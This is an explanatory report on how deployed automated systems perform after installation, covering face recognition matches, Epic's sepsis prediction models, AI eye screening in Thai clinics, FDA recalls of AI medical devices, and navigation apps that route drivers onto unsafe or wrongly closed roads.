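Good results on clear portraits may not carry over to surveillance images, a problem called distribution shift. A mugshot shows a well-lit face from the front, while a shop camera may record a blurred face from above, partly hidden by a cap. The blurred image contains less information about the person, so the culprit's photograph may score lower than a stranger's. Lowering the threshold to get a match also returns more innocent people. If f rises to one in 100,000, a search of a million photographs returns about 10 false matches instead of one. The relevant accuracy is therefore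 the one measured on images like those police actually have.

### How a witness can turn a lead into an accusation

Police can treat a face match as a lead, a reason to look for evidence about someone. An obvious next step is to show a witness the person's photograph among several others and ask the witness to pick out the culprit. If the witness picks the matched person, the two results are not independent evidence, though they may seem to be, because the system selected that person for looking like the culprit.

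Suppose, as in the smaller database above, a match has a 31 per cent chance of being correct, or odds of 450 to 1,000. A witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time, and mistakenly picks an innocent suspect 5 per cent of the time if that suspect came to police attention for an unrelated reason. An identification would then multiply the odds by 12 (60 divided by 5), raising the chance of guilt to 84 per cent. But an innocent person selected by the search may closely resemble the culprit. If the witness mistakenly picks that person 40 per cent of the time, the identification multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance of guilt is 40 per cent. A detective who ignores the resemblance would be fairly confident that the suspect is guilty, even though the suspect is more likely to be innocent.

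A larger database makes this worse, because the best match among 10 million strangers will usually look more like the culprit than the best among 10,000. The identification is also weaker if the witness has seen the culprit only in the video that police used for the search, because the witness and the software are then comparing the same image with the same photograph.

Evidence that does not depend on the face is a better check on a match. Phone records may place the person in another city, or a fingerprint or stolen item may connect them to the crime. Police can look for this evidence before showing the photograph to a witness. The Kenwood students faced a similar problem when the principal passed on an image from the original alert. The image added no new evidence that Allen had a gun, but officers received it as a report of an armed person.

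Fortune (2023) reports on lawsuits by Black plaintiffs who blame their arrests on such errors. A man named Quran sued the sheriff of Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, and a detective in federal court in Atlanta. His lawyer, Sam Starks, questioned the reliability of facial recognition and said that police use of it raises grave concerns about civil liberties and privacy even with standards in place.

### Weighing crimes solved against wrongful arrests

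Supporters told Fortune that face search has been vital in solving killings and missing persons cases, catching drug dealers and rescuing victims of human trafficking. These are serious benefits, but the harm from a false match depends on the case. Police could reasonably accept weaker matches when searching for a missing child, where a mistake may waste a few hours of an officer's time, than when looking for a murder suspect, where it may put an innocent person in jail.

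Supporters also say that most of the images searched are criminal mugshots, not driving licence photographs or pictures of random people. Leaving out licence holders keeps the database smaller and so reduces false matches, but those that remain fall mostly on people whom police have photographed before, some of whom may never have been convicted of anything. If police have arrested one group more often than others, its members will face more false matches even when the software is equally accurate for everyone. Critics say the software also misidentifies people of colour more often than white people, which would add to the difference.

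Judging whether the benefits of face search outweigh the harm requires more than a list of solved crimes or a list of wrongful arrests. Police forces would need to publish how many searches they ran, how many led to an arrest, what other evidence they had before each arrest, and how many of those arrested turned out to be innocent. They would also need to estimate how many of the solved cases they would have solved without face search.

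An independent tester could take surveillance images from cases where other evidence firmly identified the culprit, and search each one twice, once with the culprit's photograph in the database and once without it. The first search would measure how often the system finds the right person. The second would measure how often it returns a convincing match to a stranger when the right person is missing, which is when a wrongful arrest is most likely.

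A gun detector's false alarms are fairly easy to count because they happen every day. Sensitivity is harder to measure, since a school may go for years without a gun on the premises. Testers could have adults carry replica guns past the cameras when the building is empty. If the detector flagged 90 of 100 replicas, its true detection rate under those conditions would probably lie between about 83 and 94 per cent. They could repeat the test with the replicas in bags or under coats, and with umbrellas, phones and crisp packets to see what sets off false alarms. Districts could add their records of every police response to an alert and of weapons that staff found by other means. The weapons records would show what the cameras had missed.

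## Hospital prediction and guidance tools after installation

Hospitals can test a warning system more easily than schools can test a gun detector, because hospital records soon show which patients became seriously ill, while a school may never find out whether its detector would catch a real gun. Yet many hospitals install warning systems without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

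Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality, so even a few hours' warning could save lives.

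### How the Epic sepsis model raises an alarm

Epic Systems, an American company that makes software for patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression, the same method that the pneumonia researchers chose over neural networks. Every 15 minutes, it uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, including antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100.

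The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic recommended one between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). A patient there with successive scores of 2, 3, 4 and 13 would set off an alert at the fourth score.

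MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic trained the model on hospital billing codes for sepsis and defined its onset as the time a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained partly to predict what doctors did, and a model can do that well without detecting sepsis before they do.

### The external validation at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The table is derived from the paper's figures for a threshold of 6.

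| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays at Michigan Medicine but detected only 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

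Doctors had already treated many of the 843 patients in time. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It argued that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

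A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 1,709 it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC, which does not depend on it. Epic's point about the 183 patients is fair if staff still respond properly to an alert after dozens of unhelpful ones.

The two sets of figures differ partly because each side defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers considers a definition based on billing codes alone too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, but does not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

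### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

A model can perform worse after installation because the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data or its staff record care differently. It can also alert clinicians only after they have recognised the illness. This delay is easy to overlook because the AUC can still be high.

Suppose a ward has 100 patients, 10 of whom are developing sepsis. A model with a threshold of 6 gives every patient a score of 2 until a doctor orders antibiotics, then raises that patient's score to 20.

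| Invented ward | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders antibiotics, score rises to 20 | 9 | 9 |
| No order, score stays at 2 | 1 | 81 |

The patients form 900 pairs of one with sepsis and one without. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 729 pairs, and the two tie in 162. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.9. Sensitivity is 90 per cent and half of the alerts are correct, which is far better than the Epic model did at Michigan. But all 18 alerts are for patients whose doctors have already ordered antibiotics, and the one patient whose sepsis the doctor missed gets no alert. Before the orders, every patient has a score of 2, so counting only those earlier scores gives an AUC of 0.5.

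Kamran and colleagues ran this kind of test on the Epic model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9 per cent of which involved sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. (Lactate is a substance in the blood that can rise in severe illness.) In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

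| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When only the earliest scores were used, the positive predictive value was about the same as the base rate, so patients with an alert were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients overall.

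Part of this fall may have occurred because predicting sepsis earlier is harder, partly because the record contains less information. To test this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded scores from after the first order. The Epic model's AUC fell by more, which suggests that the model did rely on signs of clinicians' suspicion but that the harder task accounts for much of its fall.

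A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may still be unsure and could find an alert useful. For scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, regardless of any test orders, the AUC was 0.55, still only slightly better than guessing.

An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, that organisations using the model with other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. A model with a low AUC could still help, for example if an alert prompts a nurse to give antibiotics that a doctor has already ordered. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the benefit seems to depend on how a hospital uses the alerts.

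### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by the clinical criteria in Sepsis-3 (suspected infection and failing organs) instead of by billing codes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The old version kept running in the background after the new one took over the alerts, so they could compare the two on the same patients. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. In Epic's own tests, the new version's AUC had been 0.83 to 0.86.

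The new version also did much better in the test for late alerts. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

False alarms remain common. With thresholds set to detect 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis. Clinicians trying to catch sepsis in the 12 hours before it began would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

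The study's definition of sepsis is also a weakness because it counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a culture taken. Untreated sepsis therefore does not count as a missed case. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which could help a doubtful case meet the definition. In the study, recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

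Even an alert that comes before Sepsis-3 onset may be later than doctors would like. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before onset. The new model's median warning ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before onset. But clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case summary than on a busy ward, so the comparison with real orders is better evidence. The model's correct alerts had a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours over those orders.

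By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Different patients and different records

The old model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests at different hospitals, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that variation comes from differences in which scores the testers counted.

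Differences between patients also explain some of the variation in performance. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so it may be least reliable in the hospitals that most need it. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

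The new version shows a similar pattern. Its AUC was 0.90 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where 72 per cent of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 at Michigan, where 39 per cent did. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay tends to be more complicated.

A single hospital's patient population can also change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the health news outlet STAT in which an algorithm's predictive value dropped significantly over time. It attributes the drop to changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic.

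Different recording habits can have the same effect even if the patients are identical. Just as the pneumonia model seems to have treated a missing kidney test as a sign of health, a sepsis model may learn to treat any lactate result as a warning sign. The model would then raise the score of every emergency patient at a hospital that orders the test for everyone in the emergency department.

Laboratory speed also matters, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10 per cent of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan. Counting them as undetected would lower a reported sensitivity of 60 per cent to about 54 per cent at Emory and 42 per cent at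 Michigan. This is a harsh way to count, because patients who arrive that ill may get a doctor's attention anyway, but it shows how much a study's results can depend on which patients it excludes.

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold either. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60 per cent of the cases, while Emory needed 37. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would have missed many more cases.

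### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A tool can also fail after installation because of the room, the equipment or the patient's journey to the next appointment. Google developed a neural network that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had only about 200 retina specialists for around 4.5 million people with diabetes, so a tool that nurses could use in local clinics was appealing. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the company worked with the Ministry of Public Health to study the tool's use in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces.

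For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics and found that the surroundings affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The system rejected photographs that were too poor to grade. Bright rooms contributed to this, because they make pupils narrow and let less light reach the retina. Slow internet connections delayed results while patients waited. A patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to a specialist elsewhere, even if the eye was healthy.

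An invented example shows why a laboratory test would miss this. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have serious eye disease. The system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, including 12 with the disease. It detects 95 per cent of the disease in the photographs it accepts, so it finds about 46 of the 60 sick patients and overlooks about two. If only half of the rejected patients see a specialist, about six more sick people go undiagnosed. A test that used only clear photographs would still give a sensitivity of 95 per cent.

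Later results were encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its work detected 84.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared about 95 per cent of the other patients. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of all patients, for reasons including disease, ungradable photographs and poor eyesight.

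The trial is good evidence that the system can read photographs accurately in ordinary clinics. It is weaker evidence that Google solved the problems the nurses described, because it ran from December 2018 to March 2020 and ended before the field study's findings could have led to many changes. Slow connections and camera problems also affected the trial. A specialist reviewed every image as a precaution, which a country with so few specialists could not easily do for everyone.

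### Recalls of AI medical devices

Hospitals also use many AI products that no outside group has studied as closely as Epic's. For these, recalls are one of the few public signs of trouble. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is similar to one already on the market. The process does not require a prospective test on patients.

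*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). According to the manufacturers, 109 of the recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for delays or loss of function. Most of the rest were for physical or biochemical hazards, which may have been unrelated to AI.

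Of the 182 recalls, 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared the same way. The share of AI devices recalled in their first year was much smaller, about 3.4 per cent, because most had no recall and some had several.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty. This may be because testing catches faults before sale, or because careful companies both test more and make better products. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products faster. Larger companies may also have more customers to notice and report faults, so their recalls could partly reflect better detection.

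*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), which covered 903 devices, also found more recalls among those with missing information about clinical studies. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures from Lee and colleagues. Recall counts probably understate how often companies correct their software, because Lee and colleagues could not count updates that companies did not label as recalls.

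### The TruDi surgical navigation system

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of the TruDi Navigation System, based mainly on reports to the FDA and lawsuits. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies the patient's anatomy and calculates a short, valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

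In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One describes a punctured skull base, and two describe strokes after damage to a major artery.

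Both stroke patients sued. Erin Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in an operation that the AI Incident Database dates to 23 June 2022. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in 2023. She alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. When Reuters reported the allegations in February 2026, it could not verify them, and the lawsuits were still under way.

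Acclarent denies the claims and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It also says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. They often lack detail, the FDA can receive several about one event, and they do not show how many operations went well. Suppose surgeons used TruDi 2,000 times a year before the change and 20,000 times a year afterwards. Eight reports in the three years before would be 1.3 per 1,000 operations, and 100 reports in the four years after would be 1.25 per 1,000, a slight fall. If use had stayed at 2,000 a year, the rate would have risen to 12.5 per 1,000. News of the AI features or of a lawsuit could also have prompted more reports.

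Even a real increase would not show which part was at fault. A wrong position on the screen could come from the learned software, the sensors that track the instrument, or a poor match between the patient's scan and the patient's head. With the logs from an operation, investigators could replay the data with the AI features on and off and compare the displayed position with the true one. Without such evidence, the reports justify an investigation but cannot establish a cause.

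The investigation also covered at least 16 FDA reports claiming that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event, and that data display problems caused some of the others. It declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

### Monitoring after installation

A hospital can monitor a model's inputs, its alerts and how well it ranks patients. Changes in the inputs, such as a rise in missing blood counts, can give warning before any outcomes are known. The number of alerts shows how much work the model creates. Kamran and colleagues cite research in which the Epic model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19 but raised very different numbers of alerts, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the change in alerts.

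Once outcomes are known, the hospital can calculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, and check how many correct alerts came before clinicians acted. These figures can mislead because treatment prompted by an alert may prevent the outcome the model predicted, as with the pneumonia patients. Running a new model for a while with its scores hidden from staff avoids this problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not do that with the new Epic model because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

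A decline in a model's performance is slow to detect when a hospital has few cases. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its model normally detects 60 per cent of them, the number detected will vary by chance, falling between 25 and 35 in most months. A month with 25 detections is therefore weak evidence of a decline. Detecting only 150 of 300 cases over six months would be strong evidence, but by then many patients would have gone without a warning.

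Regulators can watch for faults across many hospitals, but the FDA may now have less capacity to do so. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 scientists in a unit that tested AI devices, including for deterioration over time, were laid off or left in early 2025. The health department says the agency still applies rigorous standards and is recruiting.

Some tools have performed well in daily use. The new Epic model roughly matched or exceeded the company's own AUC figures at all four health systems, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the results reported for three other sepsis systems, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, have generally been even better. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University followed TREWS for two years in five hospitals. Mayo Clinic Platform presents this study as an advance on earlier positive studies, which had mostly used old records. The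 tests of the new Epic model were shorter, from two months at Emory to about 17 months in Oregon. They also give one overall result per health system instead of monthly figures, so they would not show a gradual decline.

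## Navigation apps that send drivers onto unsafe roads

The first version of Epic's sepsis model based its scores partly on what clinicians had already entered in the record. A navigation app depends even more on stored data, because it plans routes on a map and has no view of the road.

A navigation app has four parts. A receiver calculates the car's position from satellite signals. A map stores roads as segments that meet at junctions, with details of each segment such as its length, usual speed, surface, width and whether it is open. A search procedure finds the best path to the destination. A guidance system turns that path into instructions, usually an arrow on a screen and a recorded voice.

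### How the search chooses a road

The search gives each road segment a cost, usually the expected travel time, and finds the path P with the lowest total:

T(P) = Σ ℓₑ / vₑ, summed over every segment e in P

Here ℓₑ is the length of the segment and vₑ is the expected speed on it. Real systems also add time for turns and traffic. A closed segment has an infinite travel time, so the search never uses it.

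In an invented example, a driver is going home from a party at night. A flood washed away a bridge on the shorter route years ago, but the map still shows the bridge as open.

| Segment | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Party to near side of bridge | 1 |
| Across the bridge | 1 |
| Far side of bridge to home | 2 |
| Party to main road | 3 |
| Along main road to roundabout | 4 |
| Roundabout to home | 2 |

A standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, always continues from the junction it can reach soonest. It reaches the near side of the bridge after 1 minute, the far side after 2 and the main road after 3. Home is 2 minutes from the far side, for a total of 4. The main road route takes 9 minutes, so the app sends the driver to the missing bridge.

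If someone marks the bridge as closed, the same program returns the 9-minute route. The search is correct both times, because it finds the quickest path on the map it has. Even if programmers proved mathematically that it always does so, a driver would still end up in the river when the closure was missing from the map. Live traffic data could make matters worse, because a bridge that nobody can cross never has a queue and so looks most attractive at rush hour.

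### What 158 news reports show

Plane crash investigators can use flight recorders, but personal navigation devices have nothing comparable, partly because of cost and privacy (Lin, 2021, *Understanding and Mitigating New Risks in Location-Aware Technologies*). For *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues asked police departments and two American federal safety agencies for an official database of navigation accidents, but none seemed to exist, so they used news reports.

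They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 reports, each about a different incident. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science agreed on a list of categories, both coded the same 40 articles to check their consistency, and then divided up the rest. On those 40 articles, their agreement on the technological cause had a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coding was fairly consistent, but its accuracy also depended on journalists reporting the cause correctly.

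The incidents killed 52 people. These deaths occurred in 45 incidents according to the paper's text, but 44 according to its table. The lower number is probably right, because the table's figures add up to 158 only with 44. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and another 31 incidents left people stranded or stuck, for example in remote country.

For 120 incidents, the reports had enough detail for the coders to assign a technological cause.

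| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect map attributes | 64 |
| Unclear or misleading instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 |
| Choice of the wrong place with a similar name | 8 |
| Wrong coordinates for a place name | 7 |
| Missing or incorrect roads and other objects | 5 |

Map attributes contributed to 64 of the 120, or 53 per cent. The other 38 reports lacked enough detail, so the share of all 158 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent. Map attributes would be the largest category even at 41 per cent.

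In 30 of the 64 cases the attribute was a physical property of the road, such as its surface or width, and in 17 it was the clearance height. A British couple and their children thought their device was offering a shortcut, but they spent four days stranded on an unsealed road in the Australian outback after heavy rain turned it to mud. Several trucks got into trouble on roads with low clearance. To prevent this, the app needs the height of the truck as well as the height of every bridge.

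Temporary blockages accounted for only three cases in this collection and bridge limitations for two, so missing roads were a small part of the problem. Far more often, the road existed but was unsuitable for the vehicle or the weather.

Some routes were dangerous because of a setting the driver had chosen. A Canadian couple in Nevada picked the "shortest path" option with no information about the risk, and their route included a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues argue that an app should warn users when an option may lead through unsafe areas.

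Instructions can also mislead drivers when the map and the route are right. One driver's device told her to take the first left at a roundabout. The first road on the left was a motorway exit ramp, which she entered in the wrong direction at night, and she died. The instruction was accurate if only legal turns counted, but a driver in the dark could easily count the ramp. Another driver was told to turn right at night where a railway track ran beside a motorway ramp, and he turned onto the track. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed his car, but he survived by jumping out.

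Position errors did not appear as a cause in any of the incidents, although earlier research had found that they often frustrate drivers in everyday use. However, Lin and colleagues suspect that the correction for these errors hid the mistake in three incidents where drivers went along a railway track beside a road. Because satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, navigation devices use "map matching", which moves the displayed position to the nearest road. If the track is 8 metres from the road and the device corrects errors of up to 15 metres, a car on the track appears on the road, where the driver expects it to be.

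### What the reports cannot show

The study found that 78 per cent of the incidents in which the driver's origin was known involved people from outside the area. The coders could not tell where the driver came from in 37 per cent of cases, so the figure represents roughly 78 out of 100 incidents. Visitors may be at greater risk because someone who knows a road is more likely to notice a bad route, but people also use navigation more when they are away from home. If visitors did 78 per cent of all driving with navigation, the figure would show no extra risk for them.

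Bad maps did not cause all 52 deaths. In 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half, the device had distracted the driver, and a perfect map would probably not have saved most of those victims. In five cases, people were using features they did not need for driving, such as the zoom.

Like other collections drawn from the news, this one probably over-represents deaths. But it may also miss some, because a driver who dies alone may leave no evidence that a navigation device was involved. Lin and colleagues mention both problems, and it is unclear which is larger. They also note that 97 per cent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries.

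Selective reporting may also explain some of the contrast with ordinary accidents. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57 per cent of the crashes in the study, compared with 15 per cent in a representative sample of American crashes. A truck wedged under a bridge is more newsworthy than a dented bumper, and reporters are more likely to mention the navigation device when it explains an unusual crash.

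The study's main recommendation is still sound. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies add a road to their networks only once they have good data on at least its surface and clearance, and that route searches account for the vehicle and the weather. They expect such data to matter even more for automated cars, which may have nobody on board to notice that a road is closed.

The search could then consider danger as well as travel time. Suppose a dirt track takes 20 minutes and a paved road takes 28. If the app adds a 10-minute penalty to the track after heavy rain, it recommends the paved road. Lin gives an example of Google Maps recommending a faster but more dangerous road over a slower, safer one. He built a model that predicts how safe a road is from its attributes in a public map, using data from Croatia, Greece, Slovenia and the Netherlands. The share of missing attributes differed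 between countries, which limits the method because the roads with the poorest records may be those that most need a warning.

### Philip Paxson and the bridge over Snow Creek

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. The state troopers who found him said there were no barriers or warning signs along the washed-out road, according to WHYY's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge* (2023). The State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved.

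WCNC Charlotte (2023) reports that neighbours had worried about the bridge since 2013. It stood on a private road, and both the county and the state transport department say they have no authority to repair it. After Paxson's death, community members put concrete barricades on both sides.

Paxson's family sued Google in September 2023, along with the companies and individuals they hold responsible for the bridge and the land. They allege that Google Maps directed him across the bridge on his way home from his daughter's birthday party, and that Google did nothing after several people warned it about the collapse. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. These details come from reports published that month, before any court had ruled on the claims.

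The allegation that Google was warned has the best support, because the court filing includes emails. In September 2020 a resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November an email from Google confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing it. If the emails are genuine, Google had the information nearly two years before Paxson died. The emails do not show who read the report or why the map stayed the same.

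WCNC Charlotte also found some independent evidence that the map was wrong. It compared screenshots of the location from Google Maps and a rival app, MapQuest, and only MapQuest showed a gap in the road. This makes it harder to argue that no map company could have known about the collapse, although it does not show when or how MapQuest found out.

The claim about Paxson's own route has the least public support. His wife says he put the directions home into Google Maps shortly before he left. He was therefore probably using the app, but her account does not establish which route it displayed or whether he was following it when he reached the creek. Records from his phone or from Google could settle this. Investigators could also load the map as it stood that night and search for a route between the two houses.

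Even if the family proves all of this, the map would be only one cause. A correct map would probably have kept Paxson away from the unguarded drop, but a solid barrier would have protected him even with the wrong map, as well as drivers who were not using an app. That is a strong reason to hold a bridge's owners responsible for closing it, but it does not excuse a map company that ignores a specific warning.

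### An open road shown as closed

In September 2026 Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9, a main road through Perthshire in Scotland, as closed. It diverted drivers onto a single-lane country road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry, with many bends and little room to pass.

Cars with trailers, camper vans and a large bus took the road, according to Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, a Serbian press account. When two vehicles met where neither could pass, one had to reverse. A drive that usually takes about ten minutes took up to 45. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that people in three villages could not leave their homes. Kurir warns that ambulances and fire engines could be delayed, but describes no case of this happening.

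The government agency Transport Scotland confirmed that the A9 was open and warned drivers not to follow the diversion. Google removed the false closure and said a technical problem had caused it. That explanation is too general to show whether the error came from a user's report, an outside partner's data or Google's own software.

A route search can cause a jam like this because it finds the quickest road for one car at a time. Suppose the small road can carry 200 cars an hour and the app sends 300. After an hour, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them needs another 30 minutes to get onto the road, so the ten-minute drive now takes 40 minutes. Normally an app would detect the delay and send later drivers back to the main road. But if the map records the main road as closed, the search treats its travel time as infinite, so no delay on the small road is long enough to change the route.

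A similar error occurred on the A9 during earlier roadworks between Perth and Luncarty. The Courier reported that Google Maps had been showing the road as closed since April, although it had stayed open. The app sent drivers through villages such as Almondbank. Such mistakes are understandable during roadworks, because a partly closed road and a fully closed one may differ by a single entry in a database.

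A study funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) suggests that such disruption is fairly common. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen searched the same news database as Lin and colleagues and found reports of 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023, according to SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles, especially on roads too small for them. About a third of the safety hazards were accidents, and others included damage to road surfaces and air pollution.

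This study also covers only English-language news, so it cannot show how often these problems happen. But it does count village residents who suffer from the app's routes even though they may never use it. A study of drivers could easily miss them.

The researchers say that closing a residential street to through traffic often just moves the cars to the next neighbourhood. They would prefer changes to the route search, or more information for drivers. With that information, a truck driver could choose between ten more minutes in a traffic jam and a route through a quiet residential area. This might work for considerate drivers, but a driver who accepts the delay gets none of the benefit. A rule that keeps heavy vehicles off unsuitable roads would probably be more reliable.

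### How reports and phone movements change a map

Google keeps its traffic information current using sources such as anonymous data from users' phones, information from partners such as public authorities, and problem reports from users. How well each source works varies from place to place.

Public authorities usually know when they have closed a road, but a private road like the one in Hickory may have nobody responsible for reporting a closure. The county and the state both say they have no authority over repairs there.

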